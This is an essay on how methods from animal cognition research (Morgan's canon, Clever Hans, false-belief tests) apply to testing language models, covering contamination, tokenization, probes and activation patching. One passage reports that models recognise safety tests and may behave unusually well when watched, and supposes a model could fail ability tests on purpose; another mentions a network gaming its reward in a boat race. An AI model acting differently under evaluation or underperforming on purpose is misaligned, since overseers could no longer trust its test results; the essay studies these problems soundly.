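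The default could also discourage good research. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food. Throughout that time, he could have settled for an explanation that required less sophisticated cognition, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have made the discovery if he had.

In practice, many psychologists who cite the canon suspend judgement, refusing to accept a higher explanation until they have excluded the lower ones. Fitzpatrick thinks even this guards only against accepting higher explanations too readily, although twentieth-century psychologists often accepted lower ones on too little evidence. He would replace the canon with what he calls evidentialism, the principle that nobody should endorse an explanation unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether higher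 or lower. The philosopher Elliott Sober had already written that the only "prophylactic" we need is "empiricism".

Defenders of the canon reply that lower processes are more widespread and therefore more probable. One argument for this uses a rule of probability. If A is the claim that an animal learns by association and B is the claim that it also has some higher capacity, then

p(A) ≥ p(A and B)

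The rule is correct, but as Voudouris explains, the philosopher Tobias Starzak has shown that it compares the wrong things. The alternative to "A and B" is "A without B", and probability theory alone doesn't make either more likely. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich adds that associative learning may look so widespread partly because psychologists have preferred it as an explanation whenever the data allowed.

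Appealing to simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Voudouris lists nine definitions of a simple cognitive process, some of which conflict. Associative learning is simpler than theory of mind if simple processes are those that many species share, but theory of mind may be simpler if they are those that require little experience, since an associative learner needs a long history of rewards to produce the same behaviour. In Sober's example, people and chimpanzees behave alike, and one higher mechanism in a common ancestor may require fewer evolutionary changes than two separate mechanisms.

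The critics are right to reject Morgan's canon as a general rule, but background knowledge can still make a lower explanation more probable in a particular case. Fitzpatrick grants that metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain, whereas a chimpanzee's close relation to us is a reason to take higher explanations more seriously.

Buckner, in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, takes a different view from Sober and Fitzpatrick. He would keep the canon, or a suitable replacement, as a reminder to design good controls, but he thinks it guards against only one bias. Researchers also exaggerate what people do and then require animals to match it, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. For instance, Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic about theory of mind in chimpanzees, uses "theory of mind" only for an abstract, general ability to represent mental states, but concedes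 that people don't use this ability in most everyday dealings with one another. Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that a mental operation common to people and animals should have the same explanation in both. A researcher who doubts an animal's success should therefore check whether the same doubt applies to people.

Much of this argument concerns how psychologists use the canon, which few researchers had studied. In 2025, Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina published a survey of 220 comparative psychologists. Voudouris reports that around half found the canon, the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, or both useful for designing control experiments. Halina notes that they didn't appear to treat the canon as a rule about that distinction, although authors often do in published discussions. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary on the survey, concludes that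 researchers still value the canon but apply it less dogmatically than they used to.

In an earlier survey of 210 researchers, reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021), 38.6% agreed somewhat and 31.9% agreed strongly that Morgan's canon is important to consider when interpreting results. Sixteen respondents added caveats or criticisms in their comments, and one wrote that the canon often leads to more bias.

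Voudouris proposes using simplicity to think up rival explanations, but not to choose between them. This keeps the part of Morgan's canon that would have helped with Clever Hans, which is the prompt to look for simpler explanations. Researchers would then choose between the explanations using evidence, though some critics doubt that evidence could ever be enough to do this in chimpanzee research.

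### The logical problem

In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues let a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food. One piece lay in the open, and a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often. They may have known what the dominant could see, or they may have followed a rule about behaviour, such as leaving food alone when a dominant has a clear line of gaze to it. In later experiments the researchers varied whether the dominant had watched someone hide the food, and subordinates took account of that too. A sceptic could still extend the rule to cover food that had been in the dominant's line of gaze earlier.

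The difficulty is general. Barring telepathy, as Buckner says, an animal can learn about another's mental states only from what it can observe. A mind-reader starts from an observable cue, infers a mental state and predicts behaviour from it. A behaviour-reader goes directly from the cue to the same prediction:

- Mind-reader: clear line of gaze → the dominant sees the food → the dominant will take it
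- Behaviour-reader: clear line of gaze → the dominant will take it

So any mind-reading explanation has a behaviour-reading rival that omits the inference to a mental state but predicts the same choices. Philosophers call this the logical problem. Pfungst had an easier task, because he could remove the cue and see whether Hans still answered correctly. That test doesn't work here, because a mind-reader also needs cues to what the dominant sees and would fail without them.

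The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round this in 1998, and Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later proposed a similar test. In outline, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg either of them for food. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone else act in these goggles, so it could not have learned how rim colour relates to other people's behaviour. If it begs from the person who can see, it has presumably used its own experience of seeing to work out what somebody else sees.

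Katja Karg and colleagues published a version of this experiment in 2015, using objects that all looked opaque during the test, although the chimpanzees had already learned that some were see-through. The chimpanzees used this experience to judge what a human could see when competing with them for food, but not in a task that measured whether they followed the person's gaze. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported in 2019 that great apes can also use their own experience of a barrier to anticipate where a person with a false belief will search.

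The positive results count against most of the rules that sceptics had suggested, but they don't fully solve the logical problem. The philosopher Robert Lurz had already argued that a chimpanzee might learn only that goggles of one colour block a clear line of gaze. It could then apply its old rule about gaze to the person wearing them, without any concept of seeing.

In a 2015 reply, *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Marta Halina argued that the logical problem is an old puzzle in the philosophy of science. If a theory uses something unobservable to connect observations, another theory can drop the unobservable thing, keep the connections, and fit the same observations. This applies to the theory that there are electrons and to the theory that people read each other's minds. Physicists had good evidence for electrons without first refuting the electron-free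 version, so primatologists shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard. On this view, chimpanzee research faces ordinary underdetermination, in which the evidence doesn't logically force a choice between theories.

Halina's reply works against the general argument that some rule or other will fit the results, a claim no experiment can refute. It doesn't rule out a particular rule, such as the one about line of gaze, but experiments can test that rule's predictions. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call complained in 2006 that the behaviour-reading account needs a new rule for each result, while theory of mind gives a unified explanation of them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fletcher and Carruthers made the related objection that the account "predicts" findings only after somebody has discovered them. If an account could accommodate any result, the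 results actually found give it little support.

The same kind of underdetermination arises in research on memory as well as theory of mind. The evidence for "episodic-like" memory in scrub jays comes from the way they hide food and later search for it. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner compared two computer models of this behaviour in 2023, and Voudouris describes both. One stores a list of past visits to its hiding places and consults it before hiding more food. The other keeps no list and only raises or lowers its preference for a place according to whether the food there was still good when it returned. Both models account for the results of 28 experiments. Each is precise enough for researchers to look for a new experiment in which their predictions would differ, which they could not do with an unspecified behavioural rule.

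Alex Taylor and colleagues propose signature testing, in which researchers examine the full pattern of a subject's errors, limits and biases as well as whether it succeeds. Two mechanisms that solve the same problems may still fail on different ones, so a subject's mistakes can help show which mechanism it uses.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a given result should change one's confidence. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a system either has a certain capacity or follows a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, and that there is no third possibility. Before any testing, a researcher gives the capacity a probability of 0.20 and the cue-following rival 0.80. The cue is present in Test 1, which a system with the capacity passes with probability 0.90 and a cue-follower with probability 0.80. The system passes. The probability that it has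 the capacity is now

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

Passing Test 1 is very weak evidence for the capacity, because the system would probably have passed under the rival hypothesis too. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the pass probabilities under the two hypotheses, which is only 1.125 for Test 1. Test 2 removes the cue, and Test 3 measures the capacity in a different way. Tests 2 and 3 are independent in the sense that, under either hypothesis, passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely. The system passes both.

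| Test | Pass probability with the capacity | Pass probability for the cue-follower | Ratio | Probability of the capacity after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cue present | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 0.22 |
| 2. Cue removed | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.83 | 0.44 |
| 3. Different method | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.20 | 0.72 |

To combine the tests, one multiplies the initial odds (0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25) by each test's likelihood ratio. After three passes, the odds are about 2.55 to 1, a probability of 0.72.

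The researcher then discovers that the system had seen the items of Test 2 during training. It could have memorised the answers, so suppose that a cue-follower would have passed as easily as a system with the capacity. The ratio for Test 2 becomes 1, and the odds fall to

0.25 × 1.125 × 1 × 3.20 = 0.90

which is a probability of about 0.47. This is an undercutting defeater, because the discovery is no evidence that the system lacks the capacity and only cancels the support that Test 2 seemed to give. The probability doesn't return to 0.22, since the system still passed Test 3 and nobody has found its items in the training data.

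A failure on Test 2 would have been a rebutting defeater. With the original figures, a system with the capacity fails the test with probability 0.15 and a cue-follower fails it with probability 0.70, so a failure would have lowered the estimate from 0.22 to about 0.06. If the test had a distracting feature, like the container in the experiments on dogs, and even systems with the capacity failed it with probability 0.60, a failure would have lowered the estimate only to about 0.19.

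The starting probability also matters, and part of the dispute over Morgan's canon is about how low it should be. Three passes would raise a starting probability of 0.05 to about 0.35, and one of 0.50 to about 0.91. Two researchers who started from these figures could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about the system. The assumption that there are only two possibilities is riskier, because the calculation can't reveal a missing hypothesis. The commission on Hans could have calculated its probabilities correctly without considering that he might be responding to the questioners' head movements.

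The theorem also does not determine how high the probability must be before anyone acts on it. That depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about this in animal welfare. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed that one credible indicator of sentience in one species should be enough to protect its whole taxonomic order. Michael Woodruff thought this standard too weak and wanted many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown thought it too strict for cases in which no single indicator is convincing but several weak ones all suggest sentience.

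## Why tests made for people and animals can mislead about machines

In the worked example, a researcher found that a system had already seen the items of one test. This is a constant worry with language models, because their training text includes psychology papers. The problem doesn't arise with chimpanzees, which can't read about the goggles experiment before taking part in it.

A test can lead researchers to overestimate a machine by letting systems without the tested capacity pass, or to underestimate it by making systems with the capacity fail. Both errors narrow the difference in pass probability between systems that have the capacity and systems that lack it, so the result becomes weaker evidence. Changing the test to prevent one error can cause the other.

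### Crediting a machine with too much

Contamination is the presence of test items, or of text about them, in a model's training data. To guard against it, Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write his forty tasks by hand, as Keller and Eisenmann note, so that models could not have memorised them. Models could still have learned from similar tasks. The most famous false-belief test is the Sally-Anne test, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room. Recent models do well on modified versions, but *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) points out that these keep the original's structure, so the test's fame may explain the success. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for when a model works out an answer from similar questions and answers it has seen, without having the general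 ability. One response, used in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), is to generate new stories with a program.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how familiar 21 models were with four standard questionnaires on personality, values and morals. When asked for the text of a numbered item, the models gave answers that were, on average, no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait would have been. When an item's key word was blanked out, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models were much better at identifying the trait that each item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, where guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. They could also adjust their answers to produce a requested score. GPT-5 missed the target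 by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, which seems too broad. Anyone who knows what extraversion is can see that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures it, even without having seen the questionnaire before. But the questionnaires can still mislead, because a model that can identify what every item measures can produce answers that fit any personality, whether or not it has memorised anything.

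Test items can also reveal their own answers. Students who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick the odd one out, and language models beat chance on many such questions when they see only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can do this. A model that reconstructs the missing question from the options and then answers it has done something close to the intended task, while one that picks the right option but can't reconstruct the question has probably used a shortcut.

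Shortcuts can account for most of an apparent improvement. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a model trained on questions produced in the same way as those in VSI-Bench, a test of how well models understand space from video. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model could have learned, for example, which numbers are often the right answers to counting questions. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models for such questions, so *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) combines indirect checks, such as removing the question, shuffling the options, and removing the video to see whether the score depends on it.

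A model may also change its answers when it recognises a test. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models varying numbers of personality questions at a time. Once there were enough questions to make it clear that this was a personality survey, the models' answers shifted towards traits that people admire. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), nine models showed a large bias of this kind on ordinary rating scales, but a much smaller one when they had to choose between equally flattering statements. Their answers still mostly revealed the personalities that the experimenters had told them to adopt.

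Models can recognise safety tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models the newest did best. These scores measure what models can do when asked. Models may not consider the question unprompted, though some evidently do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was in a test.

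When a model recognises a test, the effect on its results depends on the kind of test. A personality survey or a safety test is supposed to reveal how a model usually behaves, but a model that recognises it may behave unusually well. A model that recognises a false-belief test may recall the published answer. A model could also recognise a test of ability and fail on purpose, which would lead researchers to underestimate its ability.

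### Crediting a machine with too little

The most common reason for an undeserved failure is that the subject hasn't understood the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found, for instance, that weaker models' errors on a common memory test were consistent with doing a different version of the test from the one in the instructions. Comparisons with people can also mislead because people usually get more help. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models on grammar in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

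Long sums show in detail how tokenization can hide an ability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, made them start from the right by inserting commas, since a comma always gets its own token. One of their problems was 8302080 + 3529456:

| | Chunks from the left | Chunks from the right |
|---|---|---|
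| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Answer | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

When the numbers are split into chunks from the right, each chunk of the answer is the sum of the two above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. When they are split from the left, none of the answer's chunks is the sum of those above it. The first pair adds up to 1182, but the answer's first chunk holds only three digits, 118. The remaining 2 moves into the next chunk, where the 1 carried from 208 + 945 = 1153 turns it into the 3 at the start of 315.

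On 90 problems, each preceded by eight solved examples, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was right 75.6% of the time when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when they did. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, so familiarity with commas in long numbers doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The extra tokens didn't just give the models more room to compute either, since separators that kept the digits chunked from the left didn't help.

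The errors also fit the explanation. In a larger set of problems without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the answer had more digits than either number, as in the example. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second chunk begins, wrong. So GPT-3.5 apparently had a systematic way of adding that its tokenizer disrupted, and the score without commas underestimated its ability to add. Larger models were already less affected in 2023. A similar problem may explain why some models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", which leaves an 11 to compare with a 9.

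The required form of an answer can also distort a score. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) had models judge pictures by answering A or B, and also tested them with the pictures removed. Without pictures, a model that always answered A or B would score exactly 50% by design. In one such condition, 380 of GPT-4o's 384 answers were neither A nor B. Declining to judge a missing picture may be sensible, but it means that the gap between GPT-4o's scores with and without pictures partly measures whether the model followed the answer format.

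Training can leave a model with habits that interfere with a test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply that models have given in experiments: "As an AI language model, I am not capable of making decisions". Someone who scored that reply as a failure to decide would be measuring how the model was trained to talk about itself. Similarly, if developers have trained a model to deny having inner states, it will do so whatever is happening inside it, so the denial is no evidence either way.

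### Hu and Frank on auxiliary demands

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured each ability in two ways.

Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. In the more demanding one, they showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. In the less demanding one, they skipped the question and checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They compared the same two methods for predicting the last word of a passage. For reasoning, models either had to produce an answer or, in the less demanding version, only had to give the right answer a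 higher probability than the wrong ones. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50.

Except in word prediction, where they compared probabilities directly, Hu and Frank calculated the "demand gap" from the share of correct answers, p, under each method:

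demand gap = ln[p(low) / (1 − p(low))] − ln[p(high) / (1 − p(high))]

"Low" and "high" refer to the level of demand. The logarithms matter because a model near 100% has little room to improve. Suppose a small model scores 70% with the low-demand method and 50% with the high-demand one, while a large model scores 95% and 90%. The difference in scores falls from 20 percentage points to 5, but the demand gap falls only from about 0.85 to 0.75. A shrinking demand gap is better evidence that demands matter less to larger models than a shrinking difference in percentage points.

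The gap shrank as models got larger for analogies, grammar and word prediction. For problems like the one about the coat, the trend pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. In the Pythia family of models, however, the gap stayed roughly flat in several comparisons. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in larger models may therefore have been present in smaller ones that failed because of the test's demands.

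Offering a choice of answers makes a test less demanding, but it also brings back the cues that let models answer multiple-choice questions without reading them. Hu and Frank acknowledge that answer options can introduce such cues. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ by one letter leaves much less room for cues, but researchers can do this only if the developer gives access to those probabilities.

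### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who worry about attributing human capacities to machines too readily often make the opposite mistake, which takes two forms. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity being tested. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model that succeeds by a method people don't use can't really have the capacity.

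Besides the demands of the task, they discuss two other causes of failure that evaluators overlook when they commit auxiliary oversight. One is too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses before it answers. In one test item, somebody put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the missing word was too big. The model favoured "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more, although its parameters were the same. The other cause is interference inside the network. Small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic developed a general method for it, but they continued to fail on new sums until later training removed the answers they had memorised.

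It isn't always clear which demands are auxiliary. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave GPT models and people the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, and that the models counted badly unless they could run a program.

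Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. They call a demand auxiliary if the resulting failure comes from parts of the system that don't explain its successes under good conditions. Applying that rule requires knowing how the system succeeds and what the capacity includes. If reasoning by analogy includes keeping track of an unfamiliar order, counting is part of the capacity and the models' failures are evidence against their having it. If it doesn't, models that can run a program should do well on the reordered alphabets, which is easy to check.

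Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a system lacks an ability unless it works the way people do. The case against it is that ability depends on how general a method is. A network that had memorised a huge table of sums would be unable to add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, whereas a network that used a general method could add, however strange the method. Claude computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths, which is not how schools teach addition, but whether it can add depends on how many other sums those paths can handle.

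One objection is that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language, so it must be the standard. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can use human capacities as a guide to what to look for without requiring everything they find to match. Their reply is persuasive for addition and probably for keeping a running total. It is less persuasive for words that already refer to a mechanism, as Shevlin thinks "mental imagery" does, because those words don't correctly apply to a system that works differently.

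### Buckner's four comparisons

Buckner had already accused sceptics about animal minds of anthropofabulation, or exaggerating what people can do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he makes the same charge against critics of deep neural networks and answers four common criticisms of these systems.

Critics say networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could have played at most 50,000. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and its brain may replay and recombine those views during sleep, so the ten minutes might amount to tens of thousands of training examples.

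Critics also point to adversarial examples, which are images made to fool a network. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other adversarial images look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks label them with high confidence. Buckner notes that the networks had to choose a label from a list with no "none of these" option. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of forced choice, the people were good at guessing which label the network had picked.

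People can't always see how they reach their own decisions, although those who complain about opacity assume they can. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of two options, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Most don't notice, and they readily explain why they preferred the option they had rejected.

The last criticism is that networks exploit their reward signals instead of solving the problem. One network that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles collecting bonus points. Buckner compares this to the behavior of people playing the video game *Fallout 4*, who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few experience points. Nobody concludes that these players are incapable of learning, and the usual remedy is to fix the game.

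The reply about data is the easiest to test with numbers. To match AlphaGo's 100 million games, Sedol would have had to replay each of his 50,000 games 2,000 times in his head, and these would have been repeats or variations, while most of the network's games would have been new to it. The gap is also very large for language, which Buckner deliberately leaves out. By Hu and Frank's figures, Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens. A person who heard one word every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would hear about 2.5 billion. Buckner is right that ten minutes with a toy is more than one example, but language models need far more data than people. However, this difference in how they learn doesn't show what they can do once they have learned.

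Voudouris and colleagues disagree with Buckner about adversarial images. They compare networks' success at recognising objects to that of Clever Hans, because accuracy collapses after changes that people can't see, and they conclude that the networks rely on superficial features. Both sides cite a study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks trained only on adversarial images went on to classify ordinary photographs well, so the features that fool them must carry real information about objects. This supports both Buckner's claim that responding to such features isn't simply a mistake and Voudouris and colleagues' claim that the networks don't recognise objects the way people do.

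Buckner says he isn't trying to prove that networks think as people do. A fault that people and networks share can't show that networks lack a capacity people have, but networks might still lack it for other reasons. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same worry about language. Critics may expect nearly perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with competence, yet excuse people's mistakes as slips.

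### Mitchell's principles

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell set out six principles for testing unfamiliar intelligences, each to guard against a particular kind of error. She presented them in a talk at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits. A photograph of a monkey that seems to be smiling looks like a picture of happiness, but in monkeys that expression signifies terror.
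2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for the alternatives. In a 2007 study, infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down, which suggested that they judge social behaviour. But the climber had bounced at the top only after receiving help. When a second team moved the bounce in 2012, the infants' preference moved with it. The first team disputed that result, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.
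3. Vary the test items. Without the reordered alphabets, GPT-3's score on ordinary letter puzzles would have looked like evidence of an ability as general as people's.
4. Ask how the subject reached its answer. Mitchell's group gave three models puzzles in which they had to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. In about 30% of the cases where a model produced the right grid, it stated a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. People who got the grid right gave the intended rule about 90% of the time.
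5. Separate competence from performance. When the same models received the grids as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Their scores alone would have suggested that they hadn't understood the puzzle.
6. Study failures, and publish negative results. GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer. An average score would have hidden this trace of its training to predict text.

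The results on the grid puzzles depend on whether the stated rules show how the models got their answers. Mitchell thinks they largely do, because the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. But a rule made up afterwards to fit the grid would match just as well, as Claude's story about carrying the 1 matched its answer. Mitchell treats stated rules as only a first approximation to the mechanism.

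## What looking inside a learned system adds

A model may not have used the rule it states, but researchers can also study its activations directly. With a network's parameters, they can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the network with everything else the same. Nobody can do this with an animal such as a chimpanzee, because it may remember a test it has already taken and neuroscientists can record only a small part of its brain at a time.

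Looking inside a network could help with the logical problem, because researchers can search for the intermediate state that only a mind-reader would have, and alter it.

In one story that Sahin and colleagues gave to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it, and the right answer is Elm Avenue. In a matching story, Alice watches Bob move the truck before she leaves, so the right answer is Juniper Lane. The question is whether the model represents where Alice thinks the truck is.

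### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For the truck, they could run the model on many such stories, each followed by a statement such as "The truck is on Elm Avenue", and record the activations at the last token. They would label each case 1 if Alice would agree with the statement and 0 if she wouldn't. Training then adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring p as close as possible to the labels:

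p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new stories.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes like this on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Probes on many heads could detect whether a statement about the milk was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor would believe it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Each story came with a statement about oat milk and one about almond milk, so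 a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the "not" in "Noor does not see". The heads might still have combined that word with the type of milk named in the statement, without representing anyone's belief.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, in a form simple enough for the probe to read. But the result may hold only for certain wordings of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which representations of other people's beliefs changed with prompt details that shouldn't matter, while representations of the facts were fairly stable.

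A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Activations preserve much of the input, so a powerful classifier with enough examples could work out the answer from them even if the network never had. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They had trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have represented these random tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag. They then calculated

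selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, like the one in the formula above, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. For the truck stories, researchers could give each street name a random label and check how well the probe learns these labels.

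### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose a layer produced just two numbers, both of which were 1 when Alice's belief was out of date and 0 otherwise, and later layers read only the second. A probe could read the state of her belief perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would never affect the answer.

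A probe can find information in a system's activations without showing that the system uses it there. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered properties such as the tense of a sentence about equally well from networks whose training task required the property and networks whose task didn't. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe on the activations at a colour word classified perfectly whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But when they altered the part of those activations that controlled answers about belief, answers about reality changed almost as much. The model kept the two apart at a later position, where the question was, so relying on the probe alone would have meant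 looking in the wrong place.

The difference between decodable and used information can be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true statement. They broke the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. On statements not used in the ranking, removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight changed 8.5%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%.

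A model that answers wrongly may still contain information about the right answer. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. A researcher who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model had lost track of the right one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, argue that looking inside is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They also warn that a network may not use a feature even though researchers can decode it.

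### Patching activations

To find out whether activations affect an answer, researchers have to change them. Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run with activations recorded in another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, the basic experiment needs two prompts and three runs:

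1. Run the model on the story in which Alice misses the move, and record its activations. It answers "Elm Avenue".
2. Run it on the story in which she sees the move. It answers "Juniper Lane".
3. Run the second story again, but replace the output of one attention head at the last token with that head's output from the first run.

One head is rarely enough to flip the answer, so Sahin and colleagues measured how far each patch moved the model's preference. They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

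effect = (Elm − Juniper, with the patch) − (Elm − Juniper, without it)

If the difference is −4 without the patch and −1 with it, the effect is 3. The model still answers "Juniper Lane", but the patch has moved it towards "Elm Avenue".

That result would be ambiguous, because the head might carry either the answer "Elm" or the information that Alice's belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues therefore also used pairs of stories with the same right answer. Suppose that in the second story the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. "Elm Avenue" is then right in both stories, so copying the answer would change nothing, but copying a signal that Alice's belief is out of date should make the model answer "Juniper Lane", the truck's original place. Some heads had this effect, and most were not the heads that carried the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track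 Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used similar reasoning to predict that a patch would make Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer "beer" when its answers in the two original runs were "coffee" and "tea". The prediction was right, which is hard to explain if a patch only copies an answer.

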